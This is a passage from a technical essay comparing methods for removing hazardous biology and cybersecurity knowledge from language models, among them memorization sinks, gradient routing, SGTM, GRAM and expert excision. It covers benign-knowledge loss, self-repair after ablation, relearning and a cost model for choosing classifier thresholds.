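In the toy model, a benign fact moved into the retained weight only slowly, because the two weights together already predicted it correctly. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) looked for a way to speed this up, though they wanted to remove verbatim memories rather than knowledge of a subject. Their training set had 20,000 children's stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times each. The model was supposed to learn English from the repeated stories without being able to recite them.

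The first method tried was gradient masking, in which repeated stories updated only a removable group of MLP neurons and all other stories updated only the rest. This model had a much higher loss on new stories than an ordinary model, even with every neuron in place. Deleting the removable neurons raised the loss further, and the damage grew as training went on.

Ghosal and colleagues call the second problem co-adaptation and prove that it occurs in a simplified linear network. The removable neurons contribute to every prediction, so they change the error from which the retained neurons learn, even when no text trains both groups. The same kind of dependence disturbs a routed network at ablation. SGTM should suffer less from co-adaptation because it trains on some benign text with the removable parameters switched off, which their version of masking did not do.

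In the MemSinks design, every story updates a shared group containing 70% of the MLP neurons. The remaining neurons are the sinks, and each story activates a fixed 30% of them, chosen by the story's identifier. Features that help with all stories, such as grammar, get stronger in the shared neurons with every update. The exact wording of one story fades from the shared neurons as the model trains on others, but it survives in that story's sinks because other stories use them less often.

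After the researchers deleted all the sinks, the loss on new stories was about the same as for an ordinary model trained on the same text. It was lower than for a model that had never seen the repeated stories, so the general benefit of those stories must have been stored in the shared neurons. Some memorisation remained, since the loss on the repeated stories rose from nearly zero to only about two thirds of the level of a model that had not memorised them. Models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained mostly on web text, gave similar results.

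The method needs mostly consistent labels. When a repeated story got the wrong identifier 10% of the time, the sinks still isolated the memorised text. At 50%, they isolated it much less well.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) applied the idea to facts in a follow-up, *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles and gave each article its own combination of sinks. After disabling one article's sinks, they tested the model with fill-in-the-blank questions. The model retained facts that also appeared in other articles but mostly lost those found only in that article, except for the ones that a model retrained without the article could work out anyway.

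This fits the idea that duplicate learning protects a benign fact only if other text also teaches it. But the test doesn't show where the surviving facts were stored, because when Ghosal and colleagues disabled an article's sinks, they switched on those of the most similar article. A surviving fact about a river could therefore have come from the sinks for an article about a neighbouring town. The earlier experiment is better evidence that the shared neurons stored such facts, because it deleted every sink.

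Neither experiment tested false positives, but both suggest a less drastic way to treat flagged text. SGTM prevents the retained parameters from learning anything from a wrongly flagged leaflet. With sinks, those parameters could still learn what the leaflet has in common with other text. But dangerous knowledge may also recur in many documents. If each virology paper had its own sinks, the shared neurons would probably also learn facts repeated across thousands of papers.

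Giving a whole subject one set of sinks might prevent this. In another test, Ghosal and colleagues gave the seven Harry Potter books a single set of sinks in a model trained mostly on web text. With those sinks disabled, the model's loss on the books matched that of a model that had never trained on them. But Harry Potter is easy to separate because knowing about Hogwarts hardly helps a model predict other text, unlike knowledge of virology, which helps it predict a good deal of medical text.

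### What happens at the moment of deletion

Researchers discovered self-repair while studying what individual parts of a network do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a player is known for. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on an unrelated prompt, then measured the effect on the logit of the model's answer (the raw score the network gives a token before converting scores into probabilities).

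When a layer was removed, the logit fell by less than the layer had contributed. A later attention layer contributed more than before, and late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the leading answer lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these changes made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, so the compensation cannot be a result of training with missing parts.

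Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. They attribute perhaps 30% of it to the final normalisation layer, which divides the network's signal by its overall size. Let $z$ be the logit of the correct token, $d$ the head's direct contribution to it, and $S$ and $S'$ the size of the signal before and after the deletion. If nothing else in the network responds, the logit changes by

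$$\Delta z=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)z-\frac{S}{S'}\,d$$

Deleting a head usually makes the signal smaller, so $S/S'$ is slightly above 1 and everything that remains gets larger. With invented values of $z=10$, $d=0.5$ and $S/S'=1.02$, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though the network has recovered no information.

Recent work suggests that much of the rest is not real recovery either. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four models whether statements were true or false. They gradually weakened the neurons that carried most of the answer instead of deleting them at once. If backups switched on when the signal disappeared, later units should have responded suddenly at some point, but 68 of the 81 responded roughly in proportion to the change.

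Of those 68 units, 52 were what Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, which oppose the signal in the intact network and oppose it less as it weakens. Suppose some removable units add 2 to a logit and a retained counterweight subtracts a quarter of whatever they add, for a net contribution of 1.5. Deletion removes both effects, so the logit falls by 1.5 instead of 2. The network has still lost the deleted units' entire net contribution, so the difference of 0.5 is not a repair, although it looks like one.

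Some attention heads seem to matter mainly after others are gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) deletes the main heads for a task, then repeats the deletion while holding another head's output at its original value. The difference in performance is that head's repair. The growth in a head's contribution after the deletion predicted its repair in 11 of 12 tests. A head that normally counteracts the main heads, and does so less once they are deleted, would also show repair by this measure, so the result doesn't settle which explanation is right.

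Self-repair may also weaken as models grow. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. The models had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. The researchers deleted attention heads that together contributed 0.5 to the difference between the two names' logits. The smallest model made up the whole loss and ended slightly above its original score, while the largest still lost 0.38. Heads that oppose the correct answer were much stronger in the smallest model, so it recovered more when the deletion reduced their opposition.

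If this pattern also holds for routed models, experiments with small models will underestimate the damage from deletion. But the evidence comes from one narrow task, and GRAM's benign performance stayed close to that of filtered models at sizes up to 5 billion parameters.

None of these studies examined a network trained with gradient routing. They do show that self-repair cannot restore a fact stored only in the deleted parameters. At best, it uses information that remains elsewhere in the network.

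### Repairing a disturbed network

The early evidence for relearning comes from *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), which pruned the neurons most closely tied to certain concepts from small models that recognise named entities, such as people and places. Performance dropped sharply, but two epochs of retraining brought one model's F1 score back to within 0.022 of its original value. The concepts had moved to remaining neurons in earlier layers. The retraining presumably included many examples of the missing concepts, so the experiment shows that the remaining neurons had room for them, but not that unrelated text would bring them back.

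The 0.7-billion-parameter model of Cloud and colleagues is a better test for benign knowledge, because most uses of the 20 tokens they routed, such as "DNA" and "cell", are harmless. After the deletion, the model's loss on web text rose by 1.94, which means that the probability it typically gave the correct next token fell to about a seventh of what it had been.

Only 32 steps of training on educational web text repaired nearly all of this damage. A model can't learn English and general knowledge in 32 steps, so the retained parameters must have held nearly all of it already. In public discussion of the paper, the researchers described the short training as a light correction for an "internal distribution shift", meaning that the deletion had given the remaining layers unfamiliar input.

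At the end, loss was still 0.03 higher on web text and 0.18 higher on hazardous biology, and these increases are not negligible. With the illustrative exponent of 0.1 used earlier, they would correspond to compute penalties of about 10% and 49%. Some of the 0.03 could come from losing harmless knowledge about cells and vaccines, but we can't tell from an average over all web text.

A reader objected that the comparison favoured web text because the model trained on varied web pages but on only two biology documents, repeated many times. The researchers agreed and reran the test with samples from the full training mix, which includes some hazardous biology. Over 12 runs with different samples, the loss on web text again returned almost to its original level, while the loss on hazardous biology stayed about 0.1 above its own. The two subjects still differed, but by less than in the first test.

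They also reported that the web-text training alone had lowered the loss on both subjects. This would be expected if deletion disturbs the whole network, since papers on viruses consist largely of ordinary words. It makes the repair hard to interpret, because a lower loss on hazardous biology could mean better grammar, the return of dangerous knowledge, or both.

### Moving knowledge in a finished model

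Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, used exam questions to test deletion on much larger models. Their method, REX, starts from a finished mixture-of-experts model, which has many small MLPs, called experts, in each layer. A router scores the experts for every token, and only the highest-scoring ones run. The three models they used, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, run eight experts per token out of the 256 in each layer (128 in Gemma).

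For each model, they removed hazardous biology in one experiment and cybersecurity in another. REX works as follows:

1. Count how often each expert runs on target-domain text and on general web text. In each layer, copy the eight experts with the largest difference. The copies are the removable experts. Weaken the eight originals by multiplying them by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7.
2. Train the model on both kinds of text. Target-domain text can update only the removable experts and the router. General text updates the original experts and the router, and the removable experts cannot run on it. Extra loss terms push the router to send target-domain tokens to the removable experts and other tokens elsewhere.
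3. Delete the removable experts, a step that the paper calls excision.
4. Clean up the rest with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the network's internal signals on target-domain text towards a random direction while holding those on general text in place.

In four of the six experiments, Jin and colleagues set the removable experts' learning rate to zero in the second step, so these experts held only what had been copied into them. Those experiments therefore show little about misrouting during training, but they do show whether the original experts can perform adequately without the copies.

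The table gives the percentage of correct answers on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and then on MMLU. Guessing would give 25% on WMDP.

| Model and target domain | Original | After moving the knowledge | After deletion | After deletion and RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 / 82.4 | 81.8 / 80.4 | 62.9 / 78.6 | 32.4 / 77.2 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 / 85.0 | 79.4 / 83.2 | 64.3 / 82.3 | 29.6 / 81.0 |
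| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 / 74.3 | 76.2 / 74.0 | 70.2 / 72.1 | 33.6 / 68.7 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 / 82.4 | 57.6 / 81.4 | 43.2 / 81.0 | 28.2 / 80.7 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 / 85.0 | 57.9 / 84.5 | 45.1 / 84.2 | 26.3 / 84.1 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8 / 74.3 | 49.6 / 74.0 | 48.1 / 73.6 | 29.4 / 71.9 |

The paper's headline result is that deleting the removable experts lowers Qwen3.5's WMDP biology score by 48.4 points. Jin and colleagues got this figure by comparing the model after RMU cleanup with and without the removable experts reattached. With them, it scored 80.8%. Before the cleanup, deletion lowered the score by only 18.9 points, because the original experts also held the knowledge and could answer many of the questions by themselves until RMU suppressed it.

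The loss of benign knowledge also has several sources. In the three biology experiments, MMLU fell by 4.0 to 5.6 points in total, and deletion caused only a quarter to a third of that drop. The rest came from the training that moved the knowledge and from the cleanup. The cleanup lowered MMLU by 1.3 to 3.4 points after deletion, compared with 0.5 to 2.1 points when applied directly to the original models, perhaps because the models with deleted experts had less redundant knowledge.

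#### Random experts and the router's second choice

Deleting any experts might lower a model's scores, so Jin and colleagues ran a control on the Intern-S2 biology model. They took the model before deletion and removed eight randomly chosen original experts per layer, keeping the removable ones. Over five repetitions, the WMDP score averaged 78.9%, close to the complete model's 79.4%. Deleting the removable experts instead lowered it to 64.3%, which shows that the hazardous knowledge was concentrated in them.

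MMLU fell by an average of 0.8 points in the control, which deleted random experts, and by 1.0 with targeted deletion. This suggests that, averaged over all subjects, the removable experts held only slightly more benign knowledge than the same number of ordinary ones.

This is surprising, because general text still used the removable experts. The router divides its weight among the experts that run for each token. In the same Intern-S2 model, it gave the removable experts 20.2% of this weight on general web text, the highest share in any of the six experiments. After deletion, the router picks the next-best original experts instead. Earlier training had prepared those experts for this by excluding the removable ones on general text, much as GRAM prepares its core network by training with modules on and off.

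#### A disturbed ability that returned

The router's second choice doesn't always work as well as its first. Across four benign benchmarks, deleting the removable experts changed scores by a median of 0.6 points, but the cleaned cybersecurity version of Gemma 4 fell from 63.1% to 53.6% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The original model had scored 71.4%.

Jin and colleagues then trained the cleaned model, with its removable experts reattached, on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers. Afterwards it scored 72.1% on school arithmetic with the experts and 69.9% without them, which narrowed the gap from 9.5 points to 2.2. Arithmetic has little to do with hacking, so the original loss looks more like disruption from removing the experts than missing knowledge, although the instruction data may also have taught the model some maths.

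The cleanup may have contributed too. Its learning rate was at least 20 times as high in this experiment as in the other five. The paper gives no GSM8K score from before the cleanup, so readers can't tell whether deletion alone would have caused the same drop.

#### Biology and health lost the most

In the biology experiments, the drop in MMLU accuracy was concentrated in ten biology and health subjects, which make up 15% of the questions but account for 57% to 75% of the total drop. Accuracy fell by 20 to 22 points on these subjects, compared with 1.2 to 2.8 points on the others. The ten subjects probably include virology, so the developer would have wanted part of this drop, but most questions on biology and health are harmless.

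RMU alone did not cause this loss. When Jin and colleagues applied the same RMU cleanup to the original Intern-S2 without moving or deleting anything, it scored 85.8% on the ten subjects, compared with 68.2% for the full method and 88.7% for the untreated original. They conclude that RMU suppresses answers to the hazardous questions but leaves the neighbouring knowledge in place, while deletion removes both.

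Training on general text did little to make up this loss. In the biology experiments, the original experts trained on 52 to 109 million tokens of educational web pages, which must have included some biology, but very little compared with the text from which the models first learned the subject.

### Whether benign knowledge can return without the target

A developer could try to restore the lost biology through further training, but the same training might also restore the hazardous knowledge. Jin and colleagues tested this in two ways with the 250 million tokens of instruction data, from which they had removed the life-science material. In the first, they trained the cleaned model directly, without the removable experts. In the second, they reattached the experts, trained the complete model, and deleted the experts again, so that new learning about the target domain would go mostly into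 the experts. The table shows WMDP and MMLU scores after each.

| Model and target domain | Trained without the removable experts | Trained with them, then deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 63.0 / 79.4 | 42.8 / 78.7 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 64.6 / 83.0 | 55.0 / 82.5 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 55.7 / 71.7 | 41.3 / 70.5 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 35.9 / 81.6 | 27.3 / 81.3 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 35.9 / 84.2 | 29.8 / 84.0 |
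| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 35.7 / 73.3 | 34.0 / 73.3 |

Training without the removable experts returned the hazardous biology scores of Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 almost exactly to their levels after deletion but before the RMU cleanup (62.9% and 64.3%). MMLU also returned to about its level before the cleanup, or slightly above it. The training seems to have undone RMU but not the deletion. Since the training data contained almost no biology, the models can hardly have learned the answers anew, so the retained parameters must have held that knowledge all along.

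Other unlearning methods have the same weakness. RMU alone lowered Intern-S2's hazardous biology score to 37.4% in a separately tuned run, and the same training then raised it to 82.0%.

Keeping the removable experts attached during training lowered the final hazardous biology scores by 9.6 to 20.2 points and MMLU by 0.5 to 1.2 points. One likely reason for the MMLU drop is that some benign learning went into the removable experts and was lost when they were removed. This would also be misrouting, but with a router rather than a classifier deciding where the learning goes. MMLU differences this small could also have other causes.

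The next table shows how much of each loss came back when the experts stayed attached. The adjacent subjects are the ten in biology and health, except for cybersecurity, where they are four in computer science. The last two columns compare the recovery with the drop from the original model to the cleaned one.

| Model and target domain | Adjacent subjects: original, cleaned, trained | Share of adjacent loss regained | Share of WMDP loss regained |
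|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 86.9, 66.9, 72.8 | 30% | 20% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 88.7, 68.2, 76.8 | 42% | 47% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 81.5, 59.8, 66.5 | 31% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 81.8, 58.5, 65.3 | 29% | −3% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 87.4, 72.1, 77.4 | 35% | 11% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 69.7, 47.3, 59.2 | 53% | 21% |

In five of the six experiments, the models regained a larger share of the adjacent knowledge than of the hazardous knowledge, so the two don't have to return together. The computer-science figures are less certain because those subjects make up only 3% of MMLU's questions. The exception was Intern-S2 in biology, where its hazardous score rose by 25.4 points and its score on adjacent subjects rose by 8.6. Intern-S2 also relied more than the other models on the removable experts for general text, so the two kinds of knowledge may have been less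 well separated in it.

Even in the better results, most of the adjacent loss remains. After the same further training, the released biology models still scored 2.3 to 4.4 points lower on MMLU than the original models. The difference was 0.8 to 1.6 points for cybersecurity.

The dilemma is therefore mild when deletion has only disturbed the network, because a short round of training on unrelated text repairs most of the damage and teaches the model little about viruses. The dilemma is harder to avoid when the retained parameters lack the benign knowledge, because the model then has to train on medicine and biology. REX's instruction data excluded those subjects by design, so the experiments do not show how much hazardous knowledge such training would bring back.

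Whether the retained parameters can make up the loss may depend on how thoroughly the deletion removed the target domain. After disabling the Harry Potter sinks, Ghosal and colleagues trained the model on part of the books and measured its loss on the rest. It relearned the books at about the same pace as a model that had never seen them, whereas an ordinary model treated with a standard unlearning method regained the suppressed knowledge within ten training steps. A developer whose deletion worked this well could train on medical text and worry mainly about what that text teaches about the target domain. If the retained parameters still held suppressed virology, a small amount of medical text might bring it back.

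## Trading removal for fewer benign losses

Further training restores only part of the benign knowledge that deletion removes, so it is better to misroute less of it. One way is to raise the classifier's threshold so that it flags only the highest-scoring documents. It then flags fewer benign documents but also misses more of the target domain. A filtered model learns fully from the missed documents, whereas under gradient routing the removable parameters may absorb most of what the model learns from them. If so, a developer who uses routing can accept missing more dangerous text in order to flag less benign text.

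### How much the model learns from missed text

The earliest evidence is a 2024 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues hid some of the labels on their forest stories, which made up a fifth of the training text. Whenever labels were missing, routing raised the loss on forest stories more than filtering did. Nardo (2025), in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, reports that routing raised the loss by about 0.5 and filtering by about 0.3 with half of the labels. With a quarter of the labels, Nardo puts the increases at about 0.25 for routing and 0.15 for filtering.

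DEMix, the older design in which only one expert processes each text, failed this test. When any labels were missing, deleting the forest expert lowered the loss on forest stories, because the remaining expert had trained on the unlabelled forest stories and on far more text overall.

The increase in loss on other stories was proportional to the amount of text that Cloud and colleagues routed. A higher threshold should therefore help both by flagging fewer benign documents and by routing less text overall.

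Shilov and colleagues measured how much the released model learns from missed text, which they call leakage:

$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\text{target-domain tokens from which an ordinary model would learn as much}}{\text{target-domain tokens left unflagged}}$$

To find the top number, they trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and recorded the Spanish loss for each amount. They then looked up the SGTM model's Spanish loss on the resulting curve. In the earlier example, the SGTM model learned as much from 144 million unflagged Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would from 965,000, a leakage of about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition.

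In the model with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 as long as the classifier missed no more than 40% of the Spanish. Smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, leaked more at every level of missing labels.

Roland and colleagues used more realistic subjects in the GRAM test where they hid half of the labels. After deletion, the compute ratio on the four sensitive subjects averaged 0.60, compared with 0.85 for a model trained on text filtered with the same labels. A lower ratio is better here because the developer wants the model to do badly on these subjects. Virology papers consist largely of ordinary English that the model can learn elsewhere, so a ratio of 0.60 doesn't mean that 60% of the dangerous knowledge survived. The advantage over filtering came with the slightly lower benign ratio reported earlier. Roland and colleagues also had to shrink each module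 from about 10% of the main MLP layer's size to 1.25% to get good results with hidden labels.

### Putting a price on both kinds of error

Let $B$ be the number of benign tokens flagged by mistake, $M$ the number of target-domain tokens missed, and $\lambda$ the leakage. If losing a benign token costs $c_B$ and learning a target-domain token costs $c_T$, the expected cost is

$$\text{cost}=B\,c_B+\lambda\,M\,c_T$$

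The table applies this to 1,000 billion tokens, of which 36 billion belong to the target domain. The first setting uses the recall and precision of O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list on their test set, though its precision is probably much lower on web text. The second setting is invented.

| | 98% recall, 44% precision | 80% recall, 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Benign tokens flagged | 45 billion | 3.2 billion |
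| Target-domain tokens missed | 0.7 billion | 7.2 billion |
| Missed tokens times a leakage of 0.02 | 0.014 billion | 0.14 billion |

Moving from the first setting to the second saves about 42 billion benign tokens but misses an additional 6.5 billion dangerous ones. With filtering, the change is worthwhile only if learning a dangerous token does less than about 6 times as much harm as losing a benign one. With a leakage of 0.02, the limit is about 320 times. If the target domain makes up only 0.9% of the text, as the better estimate suggests, the two limits rise to about 42 and 2,100 times.

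This is why advice on thresholds differs between the two methods. Rathi and Radford suggest that developers with weak classifiers lower the threshold and accept more false positives. That makes sense for filtering because the model learns fully from everything the filter misses.

SGTM in the second setting would leave the model with less knowledge of the target domain than filtering in the first, and it would lose a fourteenth as much benign text to false flags. The SGTM model would learn as much about the domain as an ordinary model learns from 0.14 billion tokens, compared with 0.7 billion for the filtered model. SGTM keeps its advantage in removal as long as its leakage is below 0.1.

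However, the formula leaves out the fixed performance loss from training with SGTM. The 42 billion tokens saved are only about 4% of all benign text, while SGTM was about 14% behind a filtered model on general knowledge in the Wikipedia experiment. Averaged over all benign text, a developer who switched from strict filtering to SGTM with a higher threshold would probably lose more than they gained. The switch makes more sense for subjects where the classifier's mistakes are concentrated, such as biology. The higher threshold is much more attractive to a developer who has already chosen SGTM, because they take the fixed loss at any threshold.

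The formula also assumes that every token matters equally. But a model learns most from the first documents on a subject, so a small leak can be worse than its size suggests. A leak of 0.14 billion tokens is also not small in absolute terms, since Roland and colleagues' 800-million-parameter models learned virology from only 40 million tokens. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, which learned basic French from short French passages in its English training text.

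A developer would also need a classifier that can reach the second setting. The medical classifier that Glarou and Jaggi used came fairly close, with 94% precision at 51% recall. But medicine made up about 9% of their text, and high precision is harder to reach for a rarer subject.

### Would leakage stay this low in practice?

The argument for a higher threshold depends on the leakage figure, which comes from small models and an unusually easy task. The limit of 320 in the example falls to 64 at a leakage of 0.1 and to 13 at 0.5, which is not much better than filtering.

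In both the SGTM and the GRAM tests, the researchers hid labels at random, so the missed text was just like the flagged text. Raising a classifier's threshold instead makes it miss the documents with the lowest scores, which are least like those it still flags. Suppose it flags formal virology papers but misses informal laboratory notes on the same experiments. Removable parameters that have specialised in the papers may help little with predicting the notes, so the retained parameters would have to learn more from the notes. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* tests systematic misses of this kind and warns that removal fails when what the removable part learns from flagged examples doesn't generalise to the missed ones.

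The experiment that routed only 20 virology-related words suggests that absorption can extend beyond the labelled text. But Cloud and colleagues did not measure leakage in that experiment, so it can't show whether a leakage of 0.02 is realistic.

It probably also helped that English and Spanish are easy to separate. By contrast, training on medical text teaches the retained parameters about cells, proteins and infections, all of which helps with virology.

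The measurement may understate leakage. Shilov and colleagues infer how much Spanish the model knows from its loss after deletion. If deletion disturbs the network, the loss rises even when the retained parameters still hold the knowledge. They also left out the calibration step they used elsewhere to correct the crudest damage of this kind.

Leakage fell as the models grew, which is encouraging, but the largest model was only eight times the size of the smallest. Every model had the same number of removable heads and hidden units, so the removable share of the network was smaller in larger models. It is unclear whether the trend would continue in models thousands of times larger, or in models whose removable part grows with the network.

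A reader of Nardo's essay, who posts as "the gears to ascension", raised another objection. Even if the removable parameters hold the dangerous knowledge, the gradient passes through them to earlier layers, which may learn to compute much of it. The reader put the probability that a routed network would still learn the bad behaviour to a significant degree at about 63%, and suggested blocking the gradient from passing to the earlier layers. Under SGTM, the earlier layers can learn this way only from unflagged text, because flagged text doesn't update the retained parameters. The low leakage in the bilingual experiment suggests that the effect was small there, but it could be larger when training already pushes the earlier layers to learn related features.

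A better test would score the target-domain documents with a real classifier and hide the labels of the lowest-scoring ones. Comparing the result with random hiding at the same recall would show how much a higher threshold reduces removal.

### Letting flagged text update the retained parameters

A developer can also keep the threshold where it is and route less strictly. GRAM has a setting for this. In each MLP layer, it places a large main MLP, called the core, beside the small removable modules for the sensitive subjects. For an input $h$, the layer's output is

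$$h_{\text{out}}=E_1(h)+\sum_{i\ge2}m_i\,E_i(h)$$

where $E_1$ is the core MLP, $E_2$, $E_3$ and so on are the modules, and $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. In the dual-use experiments, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a specialised codebase. With 800 million parameters in the main model, each module had about 49 million.

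The two probabilities described earlier control the training. The auxiliary spread is the chance that a flagged batch updates the rest of the network as well as its module. Core robustness is the chance that a randomly chosen module takes part in a benign batch and learns from it.

Roland and colleagues varied the auxiliary spread on children's stories about 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. The table gives the compute ratios at the two extremes.

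| Chance that flagged text updates the core | Benign stories | Sensitive topics, module on | Sensitive topics, module off | Module off, after fine-tuning on those topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Going from one extreme setting to the other improved the benign ratio by 7 points and worsened removal by 20. All the labels were correct, so the 7-point gain measures how much the core can learn from sensitive stories that also helps with other stories. With false flags, the gain would probably be larger. At 100%, a little fine-tuning brought the sensitive topics almost back to the level of an ordinary model (last column). Roland and colleagues recommend a setting between 30% and 50%.

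The cost formula can be extended to include this choice. If flagged text updates the retained parameters with probability $p$, and $T$ is the number of target-domain tokens that the classifier flags, then

$$\text{cost}=(1-p)\,B\,c_B+\lambda\,(M+pT)\,c_T$$

This assumes that flagged text allowed to update the retained parameters leaks at the same rate as missed text. In the 98% recall setting, a $p$ of 50% lowers the benign loss from 45 billion tokens to about 22 billion and raises the leaked amount to 0.37 billion. A higher threshold with strict routing would reduce both, with a benign loss of 3.2 billion tokens and a leak of 0.14 billion. It would do better because it uses the classifier's scores to decide which documents may update the retained parameters, while the auxiliary spread picks batches at random.

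Looser routing helps when the classifier gives benign text high scores. If every leaflet about childhood vaccination scores high, raising the threshold will not help, but with an auxiliary spread of 50%, half of the leaflets still update the core parameters.

The effect of core robustness on benign text depends on whether a module is switched on after training. As reported earlier, keeping modules off during benign training gave the best benign ratio after deletion, 0.98. But switching one module on lowered the ratio to 0.87, because the modules had never trained on benign text and interfered with the predictions. When a module was active in 40% to 80% of benign batches, the ratio was about 0.93 with or without a module. A developer who plans to delete every module would therefore do better to keep them off during most benign training, while one who wants to switch them on for some users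 needs a moderate setting. Raising core robustness from never activating a module on benign batches to always activating one improved removal only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.71.

### What GRAM costs with correct labels

With the recommended settings, GRAM loses little benign knowledge. The next table gives the compute ratios for the children's stories. LoRA fine-tuning trains a model on benign text and then adds a small adapter for each sensitive subject. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions on the sensitive subjects as uncertain as possible.

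| Method | Benign stories | Sensitive topics kept | Sensitive topics removed | Removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The two-point difference between GRAM and filtering on benign stories is within the margin of error. GRAM, filtering and LoRA fine-tuning all reached roughly the same ratios in the 800-million-parameter models, which were trained on web pages, code and scientific papers. Only 1% of that training text was sensitive.

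The benign cost seems to depend more on the amount of routed text than on the number of modules. When Roland and colleagues made the sensitive topics a fifth of the training text, the benign ratio stayed at about 0.88 whether they divided that text among 4 modules or 20. The ratio was 0.94 in the main experiment, where the four topics probably made up less than a tenth of the text. This fits Cloud and colleagues' earlier finding that benign loss rises with the amount of text routed.

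GRAM also stayed close to filtering as Roland and colleagues increased the size of the models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and the amount of training text in proportion. On the removed subjects, both methods fell further behind an ordinary model as the models grew. This is probably because small models are still learning general language, which they can pick up from benign text, while large models gain more from facts specific to the subject.

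Large models usually add up the gradients from several small batches before each update. In the GRAM models below 5 billion parameters, all the small batches in an update had to contain the same kind of text, while the ordinary models mixed different kinds. At 200 million parameters, switching GRAM to mixed batches raised its benign ratio from 0.94 to 0.99. The same change raised an ordinary model's ratio from 0.95 to 1.00, so GRAM itself lowered the ratio by only about 0.01 in either case. This comparison has only one run per setting, but it suggests that the published results for the smaller models somewhat overstate how much GRAM lowers the benign ratio relative to an ordinary model.

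The change also explains why GRAM did unusually well on virology at 5 billion parameters with the virology module on. The researchers had repeated the sensitive text three or four times in the smaller models to compensate for the weaker training, and they kept doing so at 5 billion, where it was no longer necessary.

These results show that routing can have a small fixed penalty when the labels are correct, but Roland and colleagues did not test the effect of wrongly flagging benign data.

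### Looser masks in SGTM

Shilov and colleagues also tried loosening SGTM, mainly to see whether the complete model could be useful before deletion. The strict version has an 85% penalty even before deletion, so it isn't much use for biology.

The loosest version lets flagged text update the MLP down-projections and the embeddings. It also has four times as many removable hidden units and uses more confirmed-benign text from general subjects. The table compares the penalties on biology.

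| Version | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Strict SGTM | 85% | 99% |
| Loosest SGTM | 30% | 88% |
| Weak filter | – | 95% |

Before deletion, the loosest version had a penalty of only 3% on medicine, chemistry and environmental science, and it did 1% better than an ordinary model on general knowledge. Shilov and colleagues describe its removal as only modestly weaker than filtering. But an ordinary model would need 12% of the full training compute to match its biology knowledge after deletion, compared with 5% for the weak filter and 1% for strict SGTM. The loosest version leaves more biology in the released model than the weak filter, which is the simplest way of using the same labels. Since the loosest version differs from the strict one in several ways, we can't tell how much each change contributed.

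Shilov and colleagues also tested two variants of SGTM that loosened only the masks and kept the removable part the same size. One, described earlier, lets flagged text also update the output projections, and the other leaves the attention heads and the second MLP layer completely unmasked. Both kept more benign knowledge than strict SGTM, but at the same benign loss they removed less biology than strict SGTM and both filters did. A developer whose main concern is benign knowledge would therefore do better to filter the text than to loosen SGTM's masks in this way, at least with labels as good as Wikipedia's.

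### Withholding the module instead of deleting it

A developer can avoid destroying benign knowledge by keeping the removable parameters and switching them off for most users. Vetted users, such as a biosecurity laboratory, would get the complete model. This replaces deletion with access control and lets the developer correct a labeling mistake for an individual user. The removable experts in REX could be used the same way, since they can be reattached.

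GRAM suits this use best because each module works separately. The 800-million-parameter model performed as well on virology with all four modules on as with only the virology module on, although it never trained with all four on. LoRA adapters generally performed worse when combined. Filtering would require a separate training run for each of the 16 possible combinations of four modules. Roland and colleagues also multiplied a module's output by a number between 0 and 1. Increasing that number gradually restored the module's subject without changing performance on benign text. A developer could use this to give some users partial access to a subject, but the experiment doesn't show whether harmless medical knowledge returns before dangerous virology does.

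Withholding helps only the users who get access to the module. If the model learned about fever after vaccination in its virology module, a vetted virologist can still use that knowledge, but a parent with a sick child can't. Withholding also doesn't work for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer has to remove the module before release.

The module must also be good enough to be worth keeping. Nardo notes that routing relies on a removable part large enough to store the dangerous knowledge, and the very small one in strict SGTM evidently was not large enough.

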